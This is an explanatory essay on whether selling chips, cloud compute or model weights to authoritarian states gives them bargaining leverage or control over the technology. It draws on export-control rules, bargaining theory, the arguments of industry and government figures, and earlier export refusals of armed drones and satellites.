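# Whether selling or licensing frontier AI to authoritarian states gives them leverage

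## What is sold, and what leverage means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the computing power needed to train and run them. American companies design most of the chips and train many of the leading models, so a foreign government that wants frontier AI usually has to deal with an American seller and with the American government, which decides whether the most advanced chips may be exported. Some of the keenest buyers are authoritarian states. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia both want large data centres full of American hardware. Some officials, companies and researchers think supplying such states gives those states leverage over a technology that matters to national security. Others think these states would build the technology or buy it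 elsewhere anyway, so refusing to sell only gives up the seller's influence.

Much of the dispute is about compute, or computing power for AI, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until its output improves. Running the finished model takes further arithmetic for every answer. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that favours chip controls, calls compute a key bottleneck for every major AI company, in deployment as much as in training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months and has grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

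Compute is also easier for a government to control than the other ingredients. Ansari lists three reasons that recur in the literature: large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them; sellers can withhold advanced chips; and operations can be counted. Research ideas and training data are harder to detect, withhold or count. But better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations, so a limit on chips does more to keep them from matching the current frontier than from matching the frontier of two years earlier.

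"Authoritarian" also needs a definition. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia as closed autocracies in 2025, the lowest of four categories in the Regimes of the World index. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive and lacks basics such as freedom of expression and association. Qatar falls in the same category. The index uses data from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, but V-Dem's steering committee does not officially endorse it. In a commentary printed with the report, four of the project's five principal investigators call the index's cut-off points arbitrary. That is a problem for borderline countries, but it hardly matters for China, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, none of which is marked as an uncertain case in the report. The classification covers only domestic politics, so it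 groups the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are security partners of the United States, with China, its main rival.

### Four forms of access

A buyer can get access to frontier AI in four ways, which differ most in how much the seller can take back afterwards. The table lists them from most to least revocable.

| Form of access | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect its use | Who can copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
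| A model used over the internet | The developer, at once | The developer, who receives every request | The developer; a user can only imitate it from its answers |
| Rented compute | The operator of the data centre | The operator, in outline | Nobody can copy the chips; the customer keeps any model it trains |
| Chips delivered to the buyer | The buyer | The buyer, and outsiders if the buyer agrees | Nobody, though the buyer can move or resell them |
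| Copied weights | Each holder, for its own copy only | Each holder | Each holder, at almost no cost |

When a customer uses a model over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer sends requests and receives answers. The developer can read the traffic, refuse certain kinds of request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether, as happened in June 2026. A customer can still copy some of the model's capability by collecting answers in bulk and training its own model on them, a technique known as distillation.

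Rented compute gives the customer more freedom. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. The customer brings its own code and data. According to Ansari, the operator sees roughly what it needs for billing: chip-hours, types of chip, power draw and network traffic. Classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work, and a customer can also split a job among several providers so that none of them sees the whole.

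A cloud operator can cut off a customer's access to rented compute immediately, but the customer keeps whatever it has already trained. People who describe the cloud as the safe alternative to selling chips can easily overlook this. The operator's nationality also matters. An American company is subject to American law wherever its machines are, while an operator from the customer's own country answers first to that country's government. If the data center is in the customer's country, the government there could also seize it as a last resort.

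The seller cannot turn chips off once the buyer has them. It can withhold spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips, but this threatens a buyer who plans to keep up with the frontier much more than one who already has enough chips for its purpose. Export controls assume that someone can check how the buyer uses the chips and detect their transfer to a third country, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

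Engineers have proposed building the missing switch into the hardware. In one design, thousands of small security blocks on each chip hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops unless the owner gets a new licence. Ten thousand such blocks, at fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would take up less than one per cent of an Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023 with 80 billion transistors. But no working prototype exists, so a seller has almost no way to disable today's chips after delivery. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. The H100 already has counters that track operations, but Nvidia meant them for debugging and firmware can access them, so a determined owner could probably falsify the readings.

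Legal controls can still apply to chips after they have been installed abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under an American rule of November 2026, chips already in a foreign data centre can need fresh authorisation if the owner starts to rent them out for a restricted purpose. An owner who ignores the requirement can keep running the chips, but risks punishment and the loss of future supply.

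Copied weights are the extreme case, because whoever holds the files can run the model without its developer, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The developer cannot see or stop this. The holder still needs chips to run the model, so the weights are worth much less without compute. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which gives every government a free fallback as capable as the best of these open-weight models.

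### Two senses of leverage

People in this debate use the word leverage for two things. Bargaining leverage is the ability to win concessions because the other side would lose more if the relationship ended. Control over the technology is the ability to decide how an AI system or computing cluster is developed and used, whoever owns it. A state can have either without the other. A government that runs its own cluster of American chips decides what to train on it, but may still have to give way in every negotiation because it needs the next generation of chips. A large investor in an AI company may win concessions without operating any chips itself.

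Albert Hirschman made a similar distinction in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), whose leading example was Nazi Germany's trade with the small states of south-eastern Europe. He argued that foreign trade has a supply effect, because imports directly strengthen a country, including its army. It also has an influence effect, which comes from the power to interrupt trade that the partner would find hard to replace. Germany took a large share of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria supplied a small share of Germany's imports, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more. On Hirschman's account, selling AI chips gives the buyer the supply effect, while the influence effect goes to whichever side could more easily do without the other, which may well be the seller.

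Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made this asymmetry the centre of *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They separated sensitivity, the harm a country suffers before it has had time to adjust, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has found alternatives. A state that loses its supply of American chips is highly sensitive but not very vulnerable if it loses a year while it turns to domestic chips or rented compute, and ends up only slightly worse off. Whether to worry about the lost year or the end state depends on how much a year's lead matters, and people who disagree about export controls often disagree about that.

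In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman shifted attention from relations between pairs of countries to networks. Many global networks run through a few hubs, such as the SWIFT system through which banks exchange payment messages. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. American AI developers and cloud companies are such hubs, and the US government can use both effects as long as foreign users work through them. Once chips are delivered, it loses most of its ability to watch and can cut off only future supply, and once a foreign user has a copy of a model's weights, it can do neither. Every cut-off also gives other customers a reason to build alternatives to the hub.

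### A simple bargaining model

All three works make power depend on what each side would have without the other. A small model from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) puts numbers on this idea. Let V be the total value of a deal to buyer and seller together. Let d_B be the buyer's outside option, meaning what the buyer would have if the two sides made no deal or an existing deal broke down, and let d_S be the seller's. Neither side will accept less than its outside option, so what they really bargain over is the surplus, V − d_B − d_S. Nash's solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When the sides can divide the value freely, that means splitting the surplus equally:

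buyer's share = d_B + (V − d_B − d_S)/2

The same expression rearranges to (V + d_B − d_S)/2, so the buyer gains half a point for each point added to its own outside option or taken off the seller's.

Suppose V = 100, the buyer has poor alternatives (d_B = 10), and the seller has other customers waiting (d_S = 40). These figures are invented and show only the direction of the effect, not its size. The surplus is 50, so the buyer gets 10 + 25 = 35 and the seller gets 65. If the buyer then develops a mediocre but usable domestic substitute that raises d_B to 30, the surplus shrinks to 30 and the buyer gets 30 + 15 = 45, even if it never uses the substitute.

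Next, suppose the seller has already delivered the chips and the two sides are now bargaining over support, upgrades and conditions of use. If talks collapse, the buyer keeps a working cluster, so d_B = 60. The seller can no longer send those chips to another customer and has perhaps come to count on the revenue, so d_S = 20. The surplus is 20, and the buyer gets 60 + 10 = 70, twice its original share. Of the 35 points it gains, 25 come from its own stronger outside option and 10 from the seller's weaker one. If the seller could instead revoke access and turn to its other customers, both outside options would keep their original values and the buyer would still get 35.

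Profiting from a deal does not by itself give a buyer leverage. In the first example, the buyer ends with 35 instead of 10, but its position in the next negotiation is unchanged. Leverage grows when the deal changes the outside options, and of the four forms of access, delivered chips and copied weights change them the most. Rented compute falls somewhere between 35 and 70, because the customer keeps the models it has trained.

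A sale should be compared with what the buyer would have had, and when, if the seller had refused. If refusal drives the buyer to develop the substitute that raises d_B from 10 to 30, refusal also reduces the seller's leverage. The size of that loss depends on how good the substitute is and how soon it arrives, both of which the model takes as given.

The model also treats the seller as one party, but a chip company gets the revenue while its government bears the security risk, so a deal that looks good to the company may look bad to the government. The equal split assumes that both sides bargain equally well and know each other's alternatives, though each has reason to exaggerate its own. The model also treats revoking access as free. If cutting off a customer would lose the seller billions, the buyer may not believe the threat, and then the buyer does better than 35 even with fully revocable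 access. Finally, the model omits rival sellers, allies, and the people whom a government might watch or attack with the system.

The formula's most important omission is control over the technology. A state that gets 35 under the formula could be using its cluster to design weapons. For someone mainly worried about Hirschman's supply effect, the division of the surplus is secondary.

### Export licences and the AI Diffusion Rule

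The American government's main instrument is the export licence, which is permission to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences under the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first checks whether its product is on the control list, which has separate categories for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. It then checks whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. The buyer's nationality can trigger the requirement, as can its location. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, by May 2025 exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China, to most countries in the Middle East, and to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or a parent in China.

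BIS reviews each application under a stated policy. A presumption of approval or denial settles most cases in advance, while case-by-case review leaves the outcome open and lets officials attach conditions. A change of policy can therefore open or close a market while the licence requirement stays the same. In January 2026 BIS moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). There are also standing exemptions, such as the validated end-user programme, which lets approved foreign customers receive certain goods without a separate licence each time, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* explains. Renting out compute long fell outside these controls because BIS had advised that a provider of computing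 capacity ships nothing to its user and so exports nothing.

In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, it tried to extend this system to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave as its reasons the use of advanced models for military and intelligence work, weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and mass surveillance. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy freely. China and other states under an American arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including the Gulf states, could buy within limits.

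*Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet, gives the limits in advanced GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence. Beyond that, each country in the middle group had a cap of 50,000, which its government could double by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. A company from one of these countries that met strict security standards could apply for a status that let it buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.

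Companies from the United States and its close allies could get a more generous status that let them build data centres in most of the world. According to Mondaq, they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. A Gulf state could thus have hosted a very large cluster, provided that an American operator ran it.

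The rule also covered model weights for the first time. Exporters would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to recipients from outside the group of close allies. American and allied companies could still have moved their own weights to their own data centres, except in arms-embargoed countries, and published weights were not controlled. Of the four forms of access, the rule was strictest about weights. It rationed chips according to who would own them and did not restrict ordinary use of a model over the internet.

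Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices, the two main American designers of AI chips, objected that the limits would push customers towards China, and ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that many of the countries in the middle group protested. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

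## The two arguments and what each predicts

Older licence requirements remain in place after the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, so American officials still have to decide order by order whether to allow sales of advanced chips to China or the Gulf. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, is among the best-known advocates of refusing sales to China. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, pushed to keep the Chinese market open, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). David Sacks defended such sales while he was the White House's AI adviser, a post he left in March 2026, as Mitchell reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026). Amodei and Huang both have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want them, although Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic,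 according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

### The case against selling

Opponents of sales begin with what compute can do for a government. In January 2025 Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have that many chips. If China had them too, he thought it could put more talent and money into military uses of AI than the United States and might take a commanding lead. Without the chips in China, he expected the United States and its allies to lead for a while, and thought they might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.

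A year later Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described the uses he fears most: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government, personalised propaganda, and strategic advice better than any human could give. He expects that a powerful enough model could break into almost any computer system. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. He argues that AI would remove that limit. Michael Horowitz, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, has the more immediate worry that the military contest could peak long before the commercial one. China's military is already seeking Nvidia chips, and many American commanders believe that Xi Jinping wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027.

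Much of this is a forecast. Compute can be militarily useful even if Amodei is wrong about drone swarms, but how much is worth sacrificing to withhold it depends on how accurate his forecast is, though he says he would oppose sales to China even if powerful AI were much further away.

Amodei wants to prevent military dominance but has no objection to China enjoying the medical and scientific benefits of AI. A seller can hardly enforce that distinction after delivery, because the buyer can use the same cluster to design drugs or weapons and the seller cannot recall the chips. Delivered chips also accumulate, and Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that large numbers of older chips, linked together, can train the most advanced models. In the council's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), he considers a sale of three million Nvidia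 H200s, a chip one generation behind the company's best at the time. If four Chinese companies shared them equally, each could build a data centre about three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

The next step in the argument is that a host or a large customer can use what it has received to extract concessions. This matters more in the Gulf than in China. In Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy ask how leverage will shift over the years the deals take to carry out. Washington could withhold export licences if it thought a Gulf state had broken the terms. A Gulf government that felt cheated, or that decided AI was too important to leave to foreigners, could freeze payments, go back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips.

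Amodei also mentions expropriation, but he ranks it well below the danger from China, because a government that seized a data centre could run frontier models without being able to develop better ones. He accepts that large data centres abroad could help democracies compete with China if companies from democracies controlled them, though on balance he advises caution about very large ones in countries with weak legal protections. Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that if American companies came to depend on Gulf electricity to train their models, the hosts would gain "immense long-term leverage". In the bargaining model, this dependence would weaken the seller's outside option, regardless of who owned the chips.

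This argument also assumes that the buyer cannot get equally good chips elsewhere. McGuire compares the public plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and concludes that Huawei is falling further behind. He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity generation, and that hardware is therefore the only input Washington can use to slow China down. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that, for the Gulf, the United States is "for now, the only game in town" in large-scale AI hardware.

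These premises support two different conclusions, though people often present them as one argument. With China, the worry is control over the technology. Beijing could use the compute as it liked, and would be dangerous even if it never won a concession from Washington. With the Gulf states, the worry is mainly bargaining leverage. Evidence that the UAE keeps its promises would therefore do little to reassure someone worried about China.

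### The case for selling

Supporters of sales first argue that buyers have other suppliers. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that the Trump administration partly justified its Gulf deals by claiming that China would sell AI chips to the region if the United States did not. According to *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*, a December 2025 Bloomberg report in Transport Topics, officials allowed H200 sales to China because they judged that Huawei already offered comparably powerful systems, made by linking hundreds of weaker chips.

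Supporters also argue that refusing to sell leads buyers to fund a substitute. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips still need compute, so they spend the money at home. Their orders finance the next domestic design, and their engineers learn to write software for it. Huang put China's data-centre market at $50 billion in 2025, which gives an idea of the revenue at stake. Under Huang, Nvidia said that "three years of overbroad export controls fueled America’s foreign competitors" and cost American taxpayers billions. In RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*, the chief executive of Hydra Host, an AI data-centre company, argues more bluntly that sanctions led Beijing to finance a complete alternative at home. He also has a commercial interest, and he wants the United States to tie foreign aid and defence partnerships to the adoption of American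 AI.

But a government can fund a substitute even when nobody has refused to sell to it. The same week President Trump announced he would allow H200 sales, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in incentives for its chip industry. Amodei thinks China will develop its own chips whatever Washington does. If so, supporters of sales can count only the extra money and urgency that refusal adds, and nobody on either side has measured how much that is.

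The third claim is that selling keeps the buyer dependent. Software written and tuned for one family of chips takes time and money to move to another, so a country whose developers work on American hardware has a reason to keep buying it. In July 2025, Sacks said the United States should keep back its best chips but compete with Huawei for market share (Lowe, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*, 2025). By December he doubted that this would work. He told Bloomberg that the plan had been to take customers from Huawei with "lagging" chips, but that the Chinese government had "figured that out" and was keeping the chips out to protect Huawei.

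In the Gulf, Sacks said that the sales would make American technology the global standard before competitors caught up. According to CEPA, he also stressed that American cloud companies would own and operate most of the compute and that the UAE would pay for equally large facilities in the United States. Those two assurances answer the opponents' worry about recall, since the buyer would get something closer to rented compute than to delivered chips, but they have little to do with dependence.

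The American government's formal reasons for selling to China are more cautious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the need to maintain American technological superiority and the security benefits of American leadership in AI, but does not explain how selling to China would serve those ends. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, came closer to Sacks's argument when he said, in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". President Trump, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, cited jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers.

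BIS seems to accept much of the opposing case, judging by the conditions in its rule. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and they may ship China no more than half as many units of a product as they have shipped to customers in the United States. BIS wrote these conditions partly to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. It would have little reason to ration the chips if it believed China would get equivalent ones anyway.

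Amodei rejects the idea of winning by spreading American technology. He compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison shows how dangerous he thinks the chips are, but not that he is right, and chips have many civilian uses that warheads lack. His more useful reply is that China cannot be made "addicted" to American chips because it is determined to replace them. This is a prediction about China's behavior, so evidence can support or undermine it.

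### Four meanings of "they would get it anyway"

The phrase covers four things a refused buyer might do: build its own product, buy from a rival, get the same product by another route, or do without. A sale has a different effect in each case.

A buyer that builds a substitute loses time, and usually quality at first, but permanently improves its alternative to buying. This matters most for China. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas warns against assuming that China will follow the American path more slowly. It could concentrate its chips in a few huge clusters, train models across several data centres, or look for algorithms that need less compute. He thinks a mix of modified, smuggled and domestic chips can keep one Chinese developer close to the frontier for a time, but will no longer be enough once a single model needs millions of chips.

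A buyer can avoid most of that delay by turning to a rival, provided the rival has chips to spare. The Gulf states might turn to China, though when the United States announced the Gulf deals in May 2025, the first planned deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China involved just 3,000 chips, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, compared with the 500,000 a year that the UAE expected from America. But sales to one country can improve another's alternatives. McGuire argues that if China had plenty of Nvidia chips, its cloud companies could start building data centres around the world in competition with American ones. A Gulf ruler could then credibly threaten to turn to China, partly because of American chip exports.

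Smuggling chips, renting them abroad or copying a model gives the buyer American technology without American consent. Amodei accepts that smugglers can move tens of thousands of chips but doubts that they can move a million, since a trade worth $1 billion is much easier to hide than one worth $10 billion or $100 billion. Supporters of sales sometimes cite smuggling as proof that controls are futile, but this is hard to reconcile with their claim that refusing to sell funds Huawei. A Chinese company that smuggles in an Nvidia chip has indirectly paid an American designer and still uses American software, though Washington loses the ability to set conditions.

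Finally, the buyer may do without and train smaller models, or train them later. Refusal then has its full effect on the buyer's capability, and the seller gives up the revenue and any concessions it could have won. Many people took DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that produced a strong model at low cost, as evidence that a country refused chips can manage with few. Amodei disagreed. He judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual yearly fall in training costs. He argued that developers spend such savings on training better models, so efficiency makes each chip more valuable.

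The claim that "they would get it anyway" is rarely entirely true or entirely false, because one company can get chips in several ways at once. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of three types. Amodei, who could not confirm the reports, inferred that DeepSeek had bought some of them before a ban, that others were still legal, and that any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia has said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with export controls.

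### Measuring the effect of a sale

Sale and refusal may leave the buyer with different amounts of compute, of different quality, at different dates. Let M(t) be the compute that the sale adds in year t, and let A(t) be everything that the buyer gets by other means in that year. Then:

effect of the sale in year t = M(t) − [A_refusal(t) − A_sale(t)]

The term in brackets is the replacement compute, which is the additional compute that the buyer would make, buy or smuggle because the seller refused. People who say "they would get it anyway" are claiming that this term is about as large as M(t). Opponents think it is close to zero, at least for some years.

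McGuire estimates that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. He assumes that Nvidia would sell that many chips. He also adds the imports to a fixed forecast of Chinese production, which assumes that sales would not reduce domestic output. Supporters of sales would dispute the second assumption. McGuire would presumably answer that Chinese demand so exceeds supply that companies would buy every chip they could get from either source.

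An invented example shows how both sides can be right about different years. Suppose a sale adds 100 units of compute a year. If the seller refused, domestic factories would make 10 extra units in the first year, 40 in the second, 90 in the third and 150 in the fourth. After three years, the sale has put the buyer 160 units ahead (300 minus 140). In the fourth year, the buyer gets 50 fewer units than it would have without the sale, though its total is still 110 units higher. If domestic production without the sale would have kept growing, the sale eventually leaves the buyer with less compute overall.

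A sale can therefore do harm even if a substitute eventually becomes available. Amodei expects the decisive period for powerful AI to fall within the next several years, while China still cannot make frontier chips in quantity, so the early years of the example matter most to him. Someone who expects a contest lasting decades would give more weight to the later years.

### The tension within each argument

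The supporters' claims conflict, because a seller cannot keep a buyer dependent for long if the buyer is about to become self-sufficient. Sacks's plan for China had this problem. If Huawei's systems were comparable to Nvidia's, Chinese companies would lose little from a cut-off, so selling to them would give Washington little leverage. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, writing alongside McGuire and Horowitz in the Council on Foreign Relations collection, says that Beijing buys technology to learn from it and then build its own. She adds that when Washington imposes controls and then relaxes them, China learns to become self-reliant and to expect Washington to back down.

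The dependence argument can still hold for a buyer that could build or find a substitute but would rather not pay for it. The argument also assumes that customers are free to choose the better chip, because a government that wants to protect its own industry can keep foreign chips out, giving up their convenience to avoid depending on them.

Opponents, in turn, must explain why a seller shouldn't use the leverage it has over a buyer with no substitute. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* starts from the same premise about scarce chips and argues for using that leverage. It proposes that Washington make continued supply conditional on the Gulf states limiting their investments in Chinese chip and AI companies, replacing Chinese cloud providers in sensitive government systems, and matching American investment in the Gulf with money for data centres in the United States.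 The article warns that without such conditions, the United States would be giving its leverage away.

Opponents have two good answers. For China, they can say that no plausible concession would make up for the added military capability. For the Gulf, they can point out that leverage passes from the seller to the buyer on delivery, as in the bargaining model, so a careful seller would ask for concessions before shipping and ship in instalments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy trace American leverage in the Gulf deals to the export restrictions already in place, which gave Washington something to offer.

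Both arguments are coherent, but each is weaker when applied to every authoritarian state alike. The claim that the buyer will build its own chips is most plausible for China. Sales would most plausibly create dependence in countries that cannot build their own.

### What would count as evidence

Some often-cited facts fit both arguments. Both sides expect China to keep subsidising its chip industry, so new subsidies are weak evidence for either. China's reluctance to accept American chips can also be read either way. Sacks took it as a drive for independence, while McGuire called the earlier refusal of the H20, a weaker chip, "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones. China's response to better offers would help distinguish these readings. If China was bargaining, it should accept once the chips are good enough, but if it wants independence, it should keep refusing or admit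 only what its own industry cannot supply.

The table sets out observations that would help to decide between selling and refusing.

| Question | Supports refusing | Supports selling |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute does a refused buyer end up with? | Much less, or much worse, for several years | Nearly as much, within a year or two |
| What drives the substitute? | State money and orders, whether or not sales are allowed | Customers whom the refusal sent to domestic makers |
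| What happens to the substitute when sales resume? | It keeps growing | It loses customers and improves more slowly |
| What happens to the terms after delivery? | The buyer evades them or wins better ones | The buyer keeps them to secure the next shipment |
| Does a threat to cut off supply work? | The buyer ignores it, or the seller dares not make it | The buyer gives up something it wanted |
| How does the buyer use the compute? | For weapons, repression or cyber attacks | For civilian work that outsiders can check |

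Several of these predictions are hard to check. A buyer that behaves well may fear losing supply, or may never have wanted to misbehave, so the useful evidence comes from cases where buyer and seller wanted different things and one gave way. An announced deal is weak evidence until the parties carry it out.

Substitutes are hard to measure. Harithas argues that a country's total stock of chips matters less than the number it can concentrate in one capable developer, so a country far behind in total could still train a leading model. He also expects China to conceal its progress, and thinks the United States might not learn of a major advance until one or two years later. So when observers find no good substitute, that is weaker evidence than seeing a buyer try one and go back to American chips.

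## Earlier refusals: armed drones, communications satellites and jet engines

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China only since 2022, so it is too early to tell how good a refused buyer's substitute will eventually become. The effects of older refusals have had decades to emerge. When Washington would not sell armed drones to Arab governments, several of them bought Chinese ones within a few years. When it began to license communications satellites as if they were weapons, European makers took some of the business, although people still argue about how much. China spent decades trying to match Western jet engines, even though it had plenty of money and stolen data.

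### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement that the United States and six allies announced in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. A missile or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres belongs to Category I, and members have a strong presumption against exporting it. They have more discretion over Category II, which includes systems that fly just as far with a smaller load. Nobody enforces these rules, and each government interprets them for itself. The Category I limits suited ballistic missiles, because a simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms. But they also covered the MQ-9 Reaper, the main American armed drone, which carries about 1,700 kilograms and flies slowly enough for ordinary air defences to shoot it down.

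Until 2015, Britain was the only foreign country that could buy armed Reapers. American officials turned down requests from the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Jordan, although they let the UAE buy an unarmed version of the older Predator. Chinese manufacturers were willing to sell, and China was not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The UAE and Saudi Arabia bought the Wing Loong, and Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Iraq bought the CH-4. Both drones resemble the American designs. Their early models carried less than 500 kilograms, so even a member of the regime could have chosen to sell them. Michael Horowitz, in The Cipher Brief's *Next Gen Drones*, counts more than 15 countries with armed drones, most of which got them from China. He adds that tight American limits helped China build military ties with American partners such as Jordan.

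*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) used data from 1994 to 2019 to test whether security threats, type of government and a desire for status helped predict which countries pursued or obtained armed drones. Until 2010, type of government made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely both to pursue and to obtain them. The researchers attribute the change to China's entry into the export market, which eased supply more for non-democracies than for democracies.

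This is a correlation, and 2011 was also the year of the Arab uprisings, which may have made authoritarian governments keener on drones just as China began to sell them. But even if the uprisings raised demand, Chinese supply met much of it. The study counts drone owners and does not measure how well the drones worked. In 2019 American military officials reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s was fully fit to fly missions, and Jordan put its own up for sale that year. Chinese drones were still good enough for some purposes. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) report in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* that Saudi Arabia and the UAE carried out deadly drone attacks in Libya and Yemen.

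Washington gradually loosened its policy. In 2015 the Obama administration set out terms for selling armed drones to more countries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2017) urged the Trump administration to treat drones more like traditional aircraft and to reinterpret the regime's limits. In 2020 the administration decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, whatever their payload, and then offered the UAE 18 of a newer Reaper model. The UAE suspended talks in December 2021, partly over American restrictions on how it could use the equipment. The package also included F-35 fighters, so drones were only part of the dispute, but the UAE already owned armed drones, which made it easier to suspend the talks.

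E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the control regime helped China enter the armed drone market. China was developing armed drones for its own forces anyway, so the American refusals probably helped its manufacturers more by bringing them customers and income than by giving them a reason to start. Turkey is a clearer case of refusal creating a competitor. Unable to get armed American drones, it built the Bayraktar TB2 and has since sold it to dozens of countries.

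### Communications satellites

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after take-off. Insurers wanted to know the cause before they covered further launches, and engineers from Loral, the satellite's maker, helped review China's investigation. A committee of the House of Representatives later concluded that Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, had passed on knowledge that could improve Chinese missiles. By then Congress had passed a law moving communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the US munitions list, which the State Department administers. The change took effect in March 1999.

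American export controls on satellites affected many customers who had nothing to do with Chinese missiles. The munitions rules apply to any foreign product that contains a listed part, so a French satellite with a single listed American component needed American permission to go to a third country. Washington would not give that permission for a launch from China. Alcatel Space, a French manufacturer that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with a satellite that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. Chinese rockets launched several of these from 2005 onwards, including one in 2011 for Eutelsat, a large European operator.

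Critics of the law often cite a fall in the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing from about 73 per cent in 1995 to about 25 per cent in 2005. Figures based on revenue show a smaller fall, from roughly 60 per cent in the late 1990s to roughly 40 per cent in the middle of the next decade. Neither comparison separates the effect of the law from other causes. The Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory tried to isolate that effect in a 2007 survey of about 200 American space companies. The companies estimated that the munitions rules had cost them about $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006, or nearly $600 million a year, but many of them wanted the rules changed.

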